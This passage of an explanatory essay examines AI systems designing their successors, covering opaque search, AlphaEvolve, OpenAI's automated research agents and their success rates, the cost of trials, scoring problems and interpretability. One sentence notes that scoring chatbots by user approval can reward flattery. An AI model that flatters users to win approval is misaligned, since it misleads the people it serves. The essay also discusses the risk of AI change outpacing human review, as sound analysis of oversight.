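Google preferred the job-assignment rule partly because people could read it, which made its behaviour easier to predict and its faults easier to fix. The rule was designed by a program and is understood by people, a combination that Clune's and Cannell's forecasts leave out. But people can sometimes read a design without fully understanding it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system later proposed a circuit that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive, and Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can check that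 a circuit gives the right output for every input without having an intuition for why it is arranged that way.

### Research done by AI systems

The phrase "AI designed by AI" covers two routes. In opaque search, a program adjusts a network such as VeLO until it scores well, and the result is a set of numbers. In automated research, AI systems read papers, propose changes, write code, run experiments and report the results, much as people do. AlphaEvolve falls between the two because its search is partly blind but produces code.

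| System | What it produces | How developers score it | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | A network that guides an agent's learning | Game scores | The meaning of some predictions |
| VeLO | A network that updates weights | Final training error | Only its behaviour in tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and circuit designs | A program that the user supplies | The code |
| Research agents | Code, experiments and reports | Tests and human judgement | All of it, given enough time |

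Much of the progress of 2026 has been in automated research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

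OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives more detailed figures. In October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) gives a maximum of $23,000.

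A success rate of 46% is very useful to a researcher who checks the results, but it is too low for long unsupervised projects. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently 46% of the time, all five succeed only 2% of the time. At 79% each, all five succeed 31% of the time. Agents can test their work and try again, so their ability to notice failures is very important.

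Faster work on individual tasks does not speed up the whole field by the same amount. In September, OpenAI cautioned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with the growth in code written and experiments run. It still concluded that the agents were meaningfully accelerating its research.

These measurements are strong evidence that AI systems are taking over work in AI design, but not that the designs are becoming unreadable. None of the figures separates changes that the researchers could explain from changes that only raised a score.

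The bitter lesson extends directly to opaque search, because a general method replaces human knowledge about how networks should learn. Automated research also replaces human knowledge, but only in the designer, which can still produce an explicit rule or a short program. Handwritten rules lost in chess partly because they stayed the same until a person found time to revise them. An AI system could revise its rules whenever more compute became available. Patel raised this possibility with Sutton when he asked about researchers whose numbers grow as fast as compute.

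Sutton's point about complexity still applies. If no manageable set of rules describes what a cat looks like, AI systems doing research will not find one either, however many of them there are. Today's research agents mostly write programs that train neural networks. People can read these programs but not the trained networks, just as when humans write the programs.

### The cost of a trial

One weakness in Clune's analogy between features and learning methods is that learning methods take more compute to test. A program can test a visual feature on a labelled photograph in a fraction of a second, and KataGo could learn from millions of games because each one took little compute. To test a learning rule, a program has to train a model with it.

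Nested learning takes a large number of attempts even in very small experiments. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2023) evolved networks of only 70 units that could change their own connections to learn simple tasks, such as judging whether two signals match. Evolution ran for 1,000 generations of 500 networks, and each network attempted its task 400 times, for a total of 200 million attempts. The evolved networks did learn a task that was absent from their evolution, but it had only two possible signals and two possible answers.

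Suppose instead that training a leading model costs $100 million. A search that tried 1,000 designs at full size would cost $100 billion. Falling compute prices give limited help because developers have used cheaper compute to train much larger models, so each full-size trial still costs about as much as training the newest model.

The usual answer is to test designs on small models. At one ten-thousandth of the compute, each trial in this example costs $10,000 and the whole search costs $10 million. This works only if the ranking of designs stays the same as the models grow. VeLO, trained on small models, did badly on large ones. DiscoRL's rule, by contrast, also worked for agents much larger than those used to train it. Among the networks for predicting molecular energies, the best one at a small scale was not the best at a larger one.

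A more careful search could train each promising design at several sizes and extrapolate its performance to larger ones. Runs of 1, 10 and 100 units of compute total 111 units, about 1% of a 10,000-unit final run. This is practical for a few dozen designs but not for the millions that blind search typically requires.

When trials are expensive, it helps to think about which one to run next. An AI system that does research as people do can choose using published work and its own earlier results, which a blind search cannot do, so expensive trials will probably slow down opaque search more than automated research. A system that chooses its experiments this way can also write down its reasons, whereas the random changes that produced VeLO had none. The cost of trials is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will design its successors mainly by opaque search, but not that it will design them at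 all.

### What counts as a better design

A search also needs a score, and Clune himself explains why "more intelligent" is a poor one. Selecting bacteria for their performance on IQ tests would fail, because they would all score zero until something about as intelligent as a child had evolved. Selecting for a score can also miss better solutions. Someone in the nineteenth century who wanted to heat food faster would have funded better stoves, not the research on radio waves that eventually led to the microwave oven.

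Even well-defined problems can be hard to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the unstated constraints and scoring schemes that would lead it to valid solutions. They often realised what they had failed to specify only when they saw early results. Chatbots are harder to score than mathematics, where a solution is either valid or not. Developers want a chatbot to be honest and show good judgement, but a score based on users' approval can reward flattery instead.

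The best reply is that designers can proceed in small steps. Clune accepts that a fixed target works when the learner is already close to it. Nobody needed to define intelligence to make Gemini's matrix multiplication faster, and a long series of such gains may add up to a much better system. But this reply applies only to improvements that a program can score. OpenAI's division of labour is consistent with that limit, since its agents do well-defined tasks while people decide which results are worth pursuing.

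### Readable parts, unreadable wholes

Automated research leaves a record, but reading it may not be enough to understand the resulting system. XCON showed that thousands of readable rules can form a system that no single person can follow. Improvements to neural networks also combine unpredictably. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes to language models saved much less compute together than expected from their separate effects. People had designed all of those changes and published explanations of them, but the explanations were not enough to predict the combined savings.

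Human researchers do not always understand their own designs either. A commenter on *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* reported improving on three peer-reviewed methods from 2021, each time because the original researchers had not fully understood why their technique worked. They also found two obvious bugs in a fairly popular software library for training networks. The code still worked, though less well, because training had compensated for the errors. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the handmade methods AI might replace are less well understood than the forecast assumes, so replacing them would mean losing less understanding.

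Cannell is mainly concerned that AI systems will eventually change faster than people can study them. He expects this to happen within a century, though perhaps not for a decade or more. He argues that more complex systems take more resources to interpret, and that developers will not become much more willing to spend them. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which gives his concern some support. A team that reads every report when its agents write ten a week will probably read only the summaries when they write a thousand.

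### Designs that come with an explanation

A system that can design a learning method might also be able to explain it. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, a 2022 paper, is a small precedent, though people did the explaining. It starts from a family of reinforcement-learning rules that includes PPO, a popular hand-designed one. Every rule in the family has a "drift" function, which discourages an agent from changing its behaviour too much in a single update. The researchers had a program learn this function as a neural network. They then studied the learned function's shape, identified the features that seemed to matter, and wrote a new rule that expresses those features as an explicit formula.

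The formula achieved state-of-the-art performance on simulated robots. So in this case people got a component they understood out of an opaque search, with little or no loss of performance. They knew which part to study because the family of rules had confined the learned part to a single function with a known purpose. VeLO's designers had no comparable framework, and their attempts to understand it produced only descriptions of what it does.

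Another reply to Cannell is that systems that design themselves may be easier to interpret. A commenter on his post argues that the parts of such a system need consistent internal representations to communicate with each other. The system must also produce output that people can read, so it must contain a translator from those representations into words. Researchers have already obtained meaningful words by applying the last step of some language models to the signals in their earlier layers. Cannell answers that a modern computer is far harder to understand in depth than one from the 1950s, even though both produce readable output. His answer seems right for complete systems, but the commenter's point gives researchers a way to start interpreting them.

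Cannell concludes that people would have to hand the work of interpretation to AI systems they already trust. People would then need a way to check a machine's explanation, since a fluent account can be wrong. The 2022 paper provides one test, in which someone writes a new rule using only the explanation. If the new rule performs as well as the original, the explanation contains what matters for performance. An AI system doing research could run this test on its own discoveries, and people could repeat it. The test is practical for a learning rule that fits into a formula, but nobody has found a way to do the same for the billions of weights that the rule trains.
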